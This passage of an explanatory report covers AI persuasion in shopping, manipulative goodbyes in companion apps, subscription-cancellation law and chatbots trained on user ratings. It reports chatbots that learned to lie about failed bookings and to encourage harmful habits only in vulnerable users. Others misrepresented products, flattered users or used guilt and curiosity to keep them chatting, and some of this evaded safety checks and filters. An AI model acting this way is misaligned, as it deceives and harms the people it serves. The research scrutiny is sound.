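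These figures don't prove cause and effect, because the chatbot chose which techniques to use. It may have linked a book to someone's tastes more often when that person had already shown interest. But the figures are consistent with the labels' weak effect, since the labels were on the sponsored books and much of the persuasion was in the descriptions of the others.

Shoppers may be able to protect themselves by asking the chatbot for a table of the options. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) builds on earlier tests by Wu and colleagues, in which most of 23 language models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when their instructions gently encouraged it. The new tests added a short request from the user. The best request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models and eliminated them in two OpenAI models. A table probably helps because the chatbot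 has to give the same facts about every option, which makes it harder to undersell the alternatives. But the tests were automated and involved no real shoppers, and a shopper who doesn't suspect anything has little reason to ask for a table.

### What the readers lost

Salvi and colleagues tested how much people valued their books by offering them $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the versions. The researchers conclude that the chatbot created genuine conviction, because people stood by a sponsored choice as often as by any other. That seems too strong, since most people in every version gave up their book for a dollar, so few can have felt much conviction about it.

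The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and let people choose again. In the persuasion versions, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels, so they apparently learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

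Most readers probably lost little, because the sponsored book was one of the five closest matches to their request and they weren't paying for it. A real shop would have reason to promote whatever earned it the highest margin or fee, which might well be a worse or more expensive product. But people spending their own money may take more care than people choosing a free book. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of product in one short session. Their results are strong evidence that a chatbot can redirect choices, but weak evidence of how much shoppers would lose as a result.

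The concealed version is manipulation under almost any definition, even if nobody lost much, because the chatbot was instructed to influence people without their noticing. The labelled version is harder to classify because people knew that the chatbot would promote some books, but probably didn't realise that its caveats about the others were part of the promotion.

### Whether personal data adds much

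The chatbot in these experiments adapted to what people typed, but it had no measure of their mood or record of their past purchases, both of which retailers often have. Experiments on other topics suggest that personal data would make a chatbot's arguments only slightly more persuasive, although the evidence is mixed.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested three ways of using personal data. The simplest added a person's initial opinion, and their explanation of it, to the model's instructions. The researchers also trained models on conversations, about half of which included details such as age, education and political party. In the third method, a separate program selected the most persuasive replies, sometimes with access to the personal details. Personalisation had less effect than general training and instructions in how to persuade.

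Other studies suggest that personalisation may add little to general persuasive technique. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a paper on AI that adapts to people's bodily signals without telling them, reviews the earlier research. GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponents, but other large studies found that targeting added little to a strong general prompt. Outperforming humans also doesn't show that a model did better than it would have without the data. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), language models only matched human writers at personalised advertisements but outperformed them with general methods of persuasion, which also suggests that general technique matters more.

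Asking people for real donations is a test closer to shopping. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in the second of two studies but not in the first. Falsely personalised appeals, which didn't fit the reader, did worse than generic ones in both. Companies that tailor sales messages to a customer's mood run a similar risk, because the software often gets the mood wrong. A cheerful message to a worried customer could sell less than a neutral one.

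Emotional style has a similarly uncertain effect on behaviour. *Sensed but Not Told* describes recent experiments in which a chatbot discussed charitable giving in more or less emotional language, or with different personalities. These changes affected people's trust in the chatbot and the empathy they felt, but had no consistent effect on whether they donated.

There is still little evidence on personalised AI persuasion. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined the results of earlier studies, only one of which had explicitly used personalisation. Researchers have also mostly tested attempts to change opinions or encourage donations, where personal data can improve the argument but usually can't change what is being offered.

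A purchase record is probably more useful for deciding what to offer, and when, than for wording the offer persuasively. A shop that knows a customer buys dog food every six weeks can time an offer well, even if the offer is plainly worded. A chatbot without a record can ask people what they like, which may be one reason why extra data does so little to make its arguments more persuasive.

### Advertising in chatbots and shops

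OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the US on 9 February 2026, according to its help page *Ads in ChatGPT*. By August it had launched them in the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea (OpenAI, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). The ads are labelled and appear below the answer for adults on the free plan or Go, a cheaper paid plan. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026).

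OpenAI chooses an advertisement partly by its relevance to the current conversation and partly by how much the advertiser bids. If personalisation is on, it can also use past chats and ChatGPT's memory of the user. According to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026), a language model interprets what the user wants over several messages. OpenAI doesn't list mood among its signals, but users can reveal their mood in conversation, for example by complaining about a terrible week.

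ChatGPT users can turn personalisation off or delete the data used for advertising, and those on the free plan can opt out of advertisements if they accept fewer messages. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI will ask people to opt in before it uses their past activity. OpenAI's help page mentions only settings that users can change, not an opt-in request, so the procedure may differ between countries.

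OpenAI says advertisements run on separate systems from the chat model, never influence its answers and don't appear near sensitive topics such as health or politics. By default, ChatGPT has no access to the advertisements. Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of clicks, but not conversations. If this is accurate, ChatGPT's ordinary advertisements are much closer to the chat placement version of the book experiment than to the persuasion versions. Outsiders can't easily check these claims, which is why Salvi and colleagues want independent audits of the instructions companies give their chatbots.

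OpenAI is also testing a format closer to persuasion. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced Sponsored Agents, chatbots that represent a business. A user who clicks on an advertisement can start a conversation with one, which OpenAI labels and keeps separate from the original chat (Schwartz, 2026, *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*). This seems fairer than a labelled promotion inside a neutral-looking answer, because the customer has chosen to hear from the seller and can go back to ChatGPT for another view.

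In AI Mode, Google's conversational search, an advertisement can appear within the list of recommendations, such as a list of the best language apps for a trip. Google calls these advertisements Highlighted Answers and labels them "Sponsored". It also uses its Gemini model to write advertisements that suit a particular question, so someone who wants their house to smell like a rainy forest may be shown the product features that match.

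Google is extending ads in AI Mode to ten more countries and, in the US, to follow-up questions (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). Google says that people click on the ads about as often as on regular product results. This could be because the ads are just as useful, or because people don't pay much attention to the ad labels. Google has also changed its privacy policy so that data from users' connected Gmail, Photos and Drive accounts can shape the ads they see in AI Mode (Osmundson, 2026, *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads*). Its separate Gemini chatbot may also get ads, since a Google DeepMind job advert points to plans for advertising based on users' conversations (Dosi, 2026, *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*).

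Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used what people tell its chatbot, Meta AI, to help choose the posts and advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram. Meta (2025) gives the example of someone who chats about hiking and later sees advertisements for boots. It says it doesn't use conversations about topics such as health, religion, politics or sexual orientation to show advertisements. Its examples of excluded topics don't include money troubles or divorce, though a seller could exploit either.

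Meta notified users of the change by email and in its apps. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, objects that the email contained only a brief update to the privacy policy. A person who sees an advertisement for boots a week after chatting about a walking holiday may never connect the two.

Amazon has the most direct interest in the outcome, because it runs the assistant and also sells products and advertising. Its Alexa for Shopping had more than 400 million users in a year, according to *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026). The assistant can draw on browsing history, shopping lists and past purchases, and customers can view and delete the details it holds about their family, pets and interests (AiSeek, *Amazon、日本で買い物AIの名称を刷新 過去90日の価格履歴も確認可能に*, 2026).

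In November 2026, Amazon began letting some American customers use its shopping assistant by text message. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon's Alexa for Shopping takes orders by text, invite-only for now*, notes that a text can show only a few products and that Amazon hasn't said whether advertisements will appear in the conversations. If they do, they will be harder to separate clearly from other suggestions than on a web page. A customer who asks for dog food and gets one suggestion also can't see which products the assistant left out.

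### Better matching without the steering

The companies mainly argue that conversation makes advertising more useful. People explain what they need in more detail to a chatbot, and Google says that questions in AI Mode are three times as long as ordinary searches. Someone who describes a bad back, a small bedroom and a budget of €400 might be glad to see an advertisement for a suitable mattress. OpenAI adds that advertising pays for free access, which helps people who can't afford a subscription.

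The book experiment offers only limited evidence that chatbots match people with books better than a search page does. People who used a chatbot were more satisfied with the experience than those who used the search page, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to say they would read it soon.

Among 1,000 shoppers, active persuasion would lead about 344 more to choose a sponsored product than chat placement would. If each of those 344 paid $3 extra for something no better, they would lose $1,032 in total. Good product matches worth $1 to each of the 1,000 shoppers would not quite offset that loss. Nobody would lose more than $3, so few people would notice or complain, and the average customer might still rate the assistant highly.

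However, an assistant can use a detailed request to find the best mattress without knowing which manufacturer has paid or steering the shopper toward it. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for comparing ways of placing advertisements in chatbot answers, describes the advantage of leaving the answer unchanged and adding the advertisement separately. The advertiser's money then doesn't affect the information people use to decide.

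In May 2026, OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) announced that advertisers could bid for each click. This payment method still rewards OpenAI for advertisements that attract attention, whether or not the purchase turns out well. A retailer has a stronger incentive to promote particular products if it earns more from them than from others. It might not need to tell its assistant to promote them, because a model trained to increase sales could learn to do so by itself.

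Salvi and colleagues suggest that regulators could require companies to keep recommendations separate from commercial goals, or restrict the techniques that shopping assistants may use. Separation seems the better rule because an inspector can much more easily check whether a model had access to the list of sponsors than whether it described a rival product in unfairly dull terms.

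## Messages that discourage customers from leaving

AI companions are chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. When someone says goodbye to one, it may reply "You're leaving already?" or hint that it has something more to say. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found that five popular apps used messages like these in 37.4% of their replies to goodbyes. In their experiments, these messages kept people chatting for longer, but not because people enjoyed it.

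Subscription companies also respond when a customer tries to cancel, usually by asking questions and offering discounts. American courts have had to decide how many of these questions and offers a customer should have to go through.

### How companion apps reply to a goodbye

An app can respond to a goodbye only if the user says one. De Freitas and colleagues searched three sets of chatbot conversations for 60 common farewells, such as "gtg" for "got to go". Farewells appeared in 23% of chats with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of chats in each of the other two sets. They were more common in longer conversations, so the most engaged users are also the most likely to say goodbye.

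The researchers then tested six companion apps. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, after which the researchers sent a goodbye picked at random from a list. They did this 200 times per app, using a new account or a fresh conversation each time so that earlier chats couldn't affect the reply. Two of the researchers classified the replies and agreed almost perfectly.

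The share of manipulative replies was 59.0% for PolyBuzz, 57.0% for Talkie, 31.0% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness, produced none, and the 37.4% average leaves it out. The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics:

| Tactic | What the reply does | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% |
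| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving hurts the chatbot | 21.1% |
| Pressure to respond | Asks questions that push the user to answer | 19.8% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will miss by leaving | 15.5% |
| Restraint | Describes holding the user back, or refuses to let them go | 13.4% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user hadn't said it | 3.2% |

The shares add up to 107% because some replies used more than one tactic.

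This count includes some fairly mild messages. The most common tactic was premature exit, as in "You're leaving already?", which a friend might say out of politeness. But even if no reply counted as manipulative for using that tactic, 246 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps still would for using others.

De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether developers asked for these messages or the models learned them in training. On Character.ai, a clingy goodbye may also come from a character that a user wrote to be clingy.

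The companies have a motive to keep people from leaving, since people who spend longer in an app see more advertisements and may buy more. But Chai carries advertisements and had the lowest rate of the five, so the motive doesn't predict the rate very well. Flourish used none of these messages. It had nothing extra to sell at the time and is a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal commitment to a social purpose. Its example shows that a companion app can operate without discouraging people from leaving, though one app isn't enough to show that Flourish's circumstances explain its record.

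### Why people stayed

De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect of the messages by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, assigned at random. People could then press a button to end the chat or carry on for up to ten minutes.

In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from an imaginary app, with one of the same manipulative replies or a neutral one. They rated on a 100-point scale how likely they would be to stop using the app. These are the average results:

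| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent after the reply | Messages sent after the reply | Intention to quit (separate experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

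In the study's headline result, manipulative goodbyes increased engagement by up to 14 times. That figure is for the number of messages people sent after the fear-of-missing-out reply, and it is so large mainly because people who got a neutral goodbye sent almost none. The fear-of-missing-out reply added about three messages and 80 seconds to the conversation.

The message "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" was unfinished, so people had to reply to find out what the thing was. In a statistical analysis of how people said they had felt, curiosity explained much of why they stayed.

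Anger helped to explain why people wrote more after every kind of manipulative reply, but not why they stayed longer. Many seem to have told the chatbot off and then left. Guilt and enjoyment did not help to explain either effect.

A further experiment with 1,160 people confirmed that enjoyment wasn't the reason the fear-of-missing-out reply worked. The reply raised average curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100, while enjoyment stayed at about 57. It worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation.

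Politeness was also part of the reason people kept writing. The researchers read 250 of the chats in which they did. In 75% of them, people repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they replied politely. One person, whose chatbot had claimed to fear being left alone, replied "You take care of yourself too". Another responded to the restraint message by offering to come back after 8 pm.

### When a longer session is a bad sign

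A company that judges its chatbot by session length would count all five manipulative replies as successes, even when users responded with messages such as "Are you threatening me?" The emotional neglect message ("I exist solely for you, remember?") more than doubled the time people stayed, but it also raised their intention to quit from 46 to 70 and made them much more inclined to criticise the app to others.

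Suppose 10,000 users say goodbye in one day and the restraint message keeps each of them in the app for another 47 seconds, adding about 131 hours of use. If the message also leads 2% of those users to cancel a €10 monthly subscription, the company loses €2,000 a month. The extra hours appear in that day's figures, but the cancellations may come weeks later, when nobody connects them with the message.

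No one has yet followed the same users through both stages. Different people took part in the two experiments, and those who rated their intention to quit had only read a few lines about an app they didn't use. De Freitas and colleagues left measuring trust to future research, but they found that people saw all five tactics as more manipulative than the neutral reply.

The fear-of-missing-out message is the most worrying because it kept people longest without making them noticeably more likely to quit. A company could track both session length and cancellations and still see no reason to stop using it. The neutral reply in that experiment was a rather curt "Okay. That's all for now", though, and the message might have looked worse compared with a warmer goodbye.

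Subtle tactics are also harder to notice. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral. Participants readily spotted clear violations, such as a chatbot pretending to have authority, but often missed flattery and excessive politeness or accepted them as normal.

### What carries over to customer service

Unlike ordinary support chatbots, companion apps are built to make people feel attached to them. A message like "I exist solely for you" would be absurd from a phone company. Support departments also usually want shorter chats, because long ones cost more. The 37.4% figure therefore doesn't measure how often support chatbots manipulate people, and the results for needy or possessive messages probably don't apply to them either.

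The curiosity result probably applies to customer service, since it took only five minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot. A support agent's version of the message might be "Before you go, there's an offer on your account I'd like to show you". The warning about session length also applies, because angry and satisfied customers can both spend a long time in a chat.

But leaving a conversation is different from ending a contract. The experiments measured a delay of about a minute, and people with money at stake may be harder to keep from leaving. Court records are a better source on cancellations.

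### Cancelling SiriusXM

SiriusXM, which sells satellite radio subscriptions, let customers sign up online without talking to anyone, but to cancel they had to contact a phone or chat operator, who made them offers first. The company conceded this, Newsday reports. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued SiriusXM in December 2023.

SiriusXM's service workers followed a six-part script by phone or chat, according to Kelley Drye's *NY AG Gets Serious Over Cancellation Practices*. Their instructions were to treat every "No" as "a request for more information". If earlier steps failed, they offered a smaller package, then a discount on it. They were to cancel the subscription only after these offers, Courthouse News reports. New York Attorney General Letitia James said the company's own data showed that cancelling took an average of 11.5 minutes by phone and 30 minutes online, according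 to ThePrint.

SiriusXM replied that many people who call to cancel really want a discount. Its training materials told workers to be "fast, friendly, and efficient" with customers who no longer wanted the service. However, the state said that workers' incentives depended partly on how many customers they kept, which gave them a reason to classify callers as wanting a discount.

In *People v Sirius XM Radio Inc* (2024), a judge in the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court, wrote that SiriusXM's cancellation process "may be frustrating, but it is not deceptive", because the company had told customers that they would have to speak to someone. But he ruled that SiriusXM had broken a federal law that requires a simple way to cancel. On appeal, in *Matter of People v Sirius XM Radio Inc* (2025), the New York Appellate Division agreed that the company had broken this law, and objected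 to the "multi-tiered script, multiple save offers, and pressure tactics".

In April 2026, the trial judge banned that combination for New Yorkers who subscribe online, although SiriusXM had already simplified its process. Compensation is still undecided. According to the New York Supreme Court's *People v Sirius XM Radio LLC* (2026), the company argues that customers lost only the time they spent cancelling. The state will probably also seek the fees paid by people who tried to cancel and gave up.

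The two measures could give very different results. If a customer gives up on cancelling after 30 minutes and goes on paying $15 a month for a year, the company's measure includes only the lost half hour, while the state's also includes the $180. The state's measure seems closer to the real harm, provided it leaves out people who stayed because they liked the offer.

The case has since gone to the state's highest court, which will decide whether the attorney general can also recover money for customers outside New York, according to the New York Court of Appeals' *Court of Appeals New Filings* (2026).

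### The current US rules

The federal law in the SiriusXM case is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA). It applies to online sales in which the company keeps charging the customer until they tell it to stop. According to *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026), the company must disclose the main terms before it takes payment details, get the customer's informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

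ROSCA doesn't define "simple". In 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, adopted a more precise "click-to-cancel" rule that would have required cancelling to be at least as easy as signing up. EMARKETER notes that companies would not have been able to make people who subscribed online go through a human or a chatbot to cancel.

The rule never took full effect. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, six days before companies had to comply, because the FTC had skipped a required economic analysis. The court did not reject the idea of the rule.

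The FTC restarted its negative option rulemaking in March 2026 but published no draft and asked whether a new rule was necessary, according to Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026). ZwillGen's *FTC Reopens Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026) suggests that any new version is probably years away. The FTC has reported more than 100,000 complaints over five years, according to Orrick's *FTC requests feedback on potential amendments to negative option rule* (2026).

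Companies can still face large penalties under the older laws. In 2025, the FTC reached a $2.5 billion settlement with Amazon over its Prime subscription. Miller reports that more customers will now receive payments (*Amazon settlement expands, which could mean more money for you*, 2026). In October 2026, the FTC began sending $15.8 million to customers of Cleo AI, a cash advance app. The FTC had accused the company of misleading people about the advances and obstructing cancellations (*FTC Returns More Than $15.8 Million to Consumers*, 2026).

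Some local governments have gone further. Since 1 October 2026, New York City has required companies to make cancelling a subscription as easy as signing up (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*). It is the first city rule of its kind, according to *New York City Makes It Easy to Cancel Subscriptions* (Bhat, 2026).

### Useful offers and obstruction

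A counter-offer can help the customer. Someone who uses a €15 service every week but can no longer afford it may welcome an €8 plan. The offer is useful if it addresses the reason for leaving, states the full price and length of the deal, and appears next to a button that cancels immediately.

A retention offer becomes obstruction when the customer has to get past it to leave. The judge in the SiriusXM case relied on a 2021 FTC statement that companies should not make new offers that unreasonably delay a cancellation, according to Mouse Print*'s *When Canceling Subscriptions Is Not Easy* (2026). The statement doesn't set a maximum number of offers, but an offer that the customer can dismiss immediately causes hardly any delay. A second offer after a clear refusal is much harder to justify.

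A company can check which of the two it is providing by counting the people who ask to cancel but neither accept an offer nor finish cancelling. Most of them probably gave up. If the company counts them as retained customers, its retention rate will rise as its cancellation process gets worse.

Chatbots could make cancelling much faster, since they answer immediately and can close an account in seconds. They could also make it worse, because a language model can meet every refusal with a new argument tailored to the customer's record and churn score, at almost no cost to the company. SiriusXM's script eventually ran out of offers.

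A company couldn't get around the New York order just by replacing workers with a chatbot, because the order covers any "cancellation method" that uses the banned combination. The company might argue that a chatbot that improvises has no "multi-tiered script", but the lack of a script would make little difference to a customer who has already said no three times.

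## Training chatbots to be warm and to please users

SiriusXM gave its workers a script for keeping customers, but a chatbot can learn similar tactics without one. If a company trains a chatbot to earn good ratings, and some customers give good ratings to bad service, the training will encourage bad service. Williams, Carroll and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). One of their chatbots learned to lie about failed bookings, and another gave harmful advice only to the 2% of users who rewarded it.

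A milder result of such training is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when this makes its answers less accurate. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 because of sycophancy. Training a model to sound warm can have a similar effect, even if users never rate its replies.

### How a model learns from ratings

User ratings appeal to companies because they cost nothing, whereas paid reviewers are expensive. Williams and colleagues imitated a company that keeps retraining its chatbot on thumbs up and thumbs down. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and repeated four steps:

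1. The chatbot talks to a batch of simulated users, played by another language model.
2. The simulated users rate its replies from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers count the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. In a batch of 160 conversations, that makes ten of each.
4. Training makes replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second group less likely. The updated chatbot then talks to a new batch of users.

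A model can learn to deceive users without anyone telling it to. Its wording varies at random, and training reinforces the replies users liked. If a slightly evasive reply scores 7 and a frank one scores 5, evasive replies become more common, and the next round of training starts from that more evasive model.

The researchers tried this in four settings:

| Setting | What the user wanted | What the model learned to do |
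|---|---|---|
| Booking | A flight, hotel, restaurant table or event ticket | Hide the fact that the booking had failed |
| Therapy-style chat | Approval of a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encourage the habit |
| Advice | Help in deciding whether to try something risky | Leave out the dangers |
| Politics | Agreement with a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The bad behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has over three times as many parameters as the Llama model.

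The booking assistant is the closest to customer service. In one example, a customer wants three tickets to a Broadway musical, but the ticket system returns an error that only the assistant can see. Customers tended to give poor ratings when the assistant admitted such errors. After training, it often claimed that the booking had succeeded. In other conversations it asked for more details as if nothing had gone wrong, or tried to discourage the customer, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

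A real customer would eventually discover the lie, but probably after rating the chat. The researchers made the booking system fail every time, so we can't infer from the experiment how often a real assistant would lie. But it is good evidence that ratings can reward lying when customers give them too early.

### Bad behaviour towards 2% of users

In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. That is unrealistic for the therapy-style chats, since many people who ask for help with gambling would be annoyed by a chatbot that encouraged it. Williams and colleagues therefore created vulnerable users, who rewarded such encouragement, and others who rewarded sound advice. The chatbot also received notes on each user, describing the vulnerable ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

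Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A note that calls someone gullible is a strong hint, so the researchers replaced it with an arbitrary one, saying that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target people who liked red, faster than it had learned from the original notes. In another version, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others. Half the users were vulnerable in these follow-up tests, which gave the model far more examples to learn from than the 2% test did.

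Some simple arithmetic shows why information about users matters so much. Suppose vulnerable users rate good advice 4 and harmful encouragement 9, while other users rate them 8 and 2. If p is the probability that a user is vulnerable, encouragement earns the higher rating on average when:

5p > 6(1 − p), or p > 0.55

When a model has no information about the user, p is 0.02, so good advice earns far more. If a cue raises p to 0.9, good advice earns less. A company's record of past interactions contains many possible cues, such as how often a customer has accepted an offer or dropped a complaint.

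This behaviour counts as manipulation by most tests. The model systematically influences people without their noticing and leaves them worse off. But no manager wrote a rule telling it to do so, and the company may know as little about it as the users do.

### Why average checks miss it

Suppose the same ratings apply to 1,000 users, 20 of whom are vulnerable, and an independent reviewer scores good advice 9 and harmful encouragement 1.

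| What the chatbot does | Average user rating | Average reviewer score | Users who get harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone good advice | 7.92 | 9.00 | 0 |
| Encourages everyone | 2.14 | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| Encourages only the vulnerable | 8.02 | 8.84 | 20 |

The selective chatbot gets the highest user rating, so training favours it. Its average quality is only 0.16 points lower than the honest chatbot's, a difference a company could easily put down to chance. A reviewer who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 35% chance of seeing none of the 20 bad ones.

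Standard tests may not detect the problem, because their questions don't contain the cues that trigger the bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues ran public tests for sycophancy and toxic language on their models. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as before training. Even the models trained only on users who rewarded bad behaviour often showed no change.

Looking at the 20 users separately would expose the problem, since their average quality score falls from 9 to 1. But the company would have to know which group to examine, and the experiment with favourite colours suggests it could be one that nobody would think of. It may be easier to search for conversations that users rated highly but an independent reviewer rated poorly. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting suspicious replies to the kinds of message used in training. Only the developer can do this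 thoroughly, but a retailer that rents a chatbot can check its own customers' chats.

### Remedies that partly failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into each round. Even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data, the harmful behaviour in the therapy-style chats fell only slightly. But the models' scores on the public tests improved, so a company relying on those scores would have thought the remedy had worked.

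They also had another language model read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but it partly backfired with the booking assistant, which stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to talk customers out of booking instead. The filter let many of these subtler replies through, even though it had access to the hidden error messages and its instructions listed concealing an error as an example of deception.

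Reading the model's reasoning wasn't a reliable safeguard either. When the researchers had a model write private notes before each reply, the notes almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Such notes may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

### Satisfied shoppers who bought the wrong thing

These experiments used small models from 2024 and no real people. Later studies have confirmed that training on satisfaction can make a chatbot mislead its users, but none of those described here repeated the 2% test on real customers.

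The nearest to customer service is a shopping chatbot that Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained on ratings from simulated customers. Each customer needed a product with a particular feature, and only the chatbot could see the full specifications. The researchers measured how much the customer really benefited:

- If the product had the feature, the benefit was the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid.
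- If it lacked the feature, the benefit was −1.
- If the customer bought nothing, it was 0.

For example, if the cheapest 8K television costs €1,600, a customer who pays €2,000 for a different 8K set gets 0.8. One who buys a 4K set by mistake gets −1.

When customers rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training, but their real benefit fell so low that the average customer would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a marketplace test, where training on evaluators' preferences increased both their satisfaction and the chatbot's use of half-truths and unverified claims.

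Liang and colleagues addressed this by showing customers a simulated outcome of the purchase before asking for a rating. Satisfaction and real benefit then rose together. The simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about the product, so exaggeration no longer improves the rating. Real people in an online study also made better choices with a chatbot trained this way and were more satisfied with it.

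In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe training a model at Meta to earn more of the heart reactions that people can add to Meta AI's replies. They kept separate goals for helpfulness and safety, and tested three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts for each version.

| Version | Increase in hearts | Fall in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
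|---|---|---|---|
| No training on hearts | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 9.7% | 4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 28% | 16% | 2.8% |

People tend to give hearts at the end of a friendly conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye more often. In one chat, the aggressive version answered gibberish with repeated goodbyes. Companion apps often try to delay a goodbye, but this model's training did not reward longer chats.

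The trick was silly rather than sinister, and it earned few extra hearts. Even the aggressive version received hearts on only about 0.13% of its replies. The fall in helpfulness matters more, and a company that tracked only hearts would have missed it. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Han and colleagues compared types of conversation rather than types of person, so their results don't show whether the model treated vulnerable people differently.

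### Models trained to sell

A company could train a chatbot on sales instead of ratings. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. For each product, 20 simulated customers chose between two pitches, and the researchers trained the model on the winner. A second method also trained it to predict what customers thought of each pitch. The researchers instructed the models to stay truthful.

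The table shows the share of pitches that misrepresented the product, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Model | Before training | Trained on winning pitches | Also trained on customers' thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |

In one case, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone.

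The increases are small, at most about five extra misleading pitches per 1,000. El and Zou's abstract makes them sound larger by reporting a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, which is a relative increase from 2.28% to 2.60%. The abstract pairs this with a 6.3% increase in sales, but the two figures seem to come from different training methods. Qwen's pitches were hardly more successful after training, yet their rate of misrepresentation rose by more than Llama's, so the results don't show a simple trade-off between honesty and sales.

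The persuasion carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitches to the original model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. They said which pitch would make them more likely to buy, but didn't spend any money.

A shop that wants to steer its customers will do so much more effectively by instructing a chatbot to promote certain products than by training it for sales. The danger of training for sales is that an honest company might mislead customers without meaning to. The largest increase in the table would mean about 5,200 more misleading pitches per million.

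### Sycophancy without ratings

A company that ignores its customers' ratings can still end up with a sycophantic chatbot. Developers typically train a model first to predict text, then to imitate example replies, and finally to produce replies that people prefer. Many researchers have blamed this last stage for sycophancy.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* by running three sycophancy tests on three families of open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. These results suggest that example replies deserve as much scrutiny as ratings. They don't contradict the findings of Williams and colleagues, who deliberately trained on users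 who rewarded bad behaviour.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that training chatbots on warm replies can do harm even when the replies are meant to be accurate. The researchers, from the Oxford Internet Institute, took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style. They told it to keep the exact meaning and facts. They checked 50 of the rewrites and then trained five models on the rewritten replies, ranging from a small Llama model to GPT-4o.

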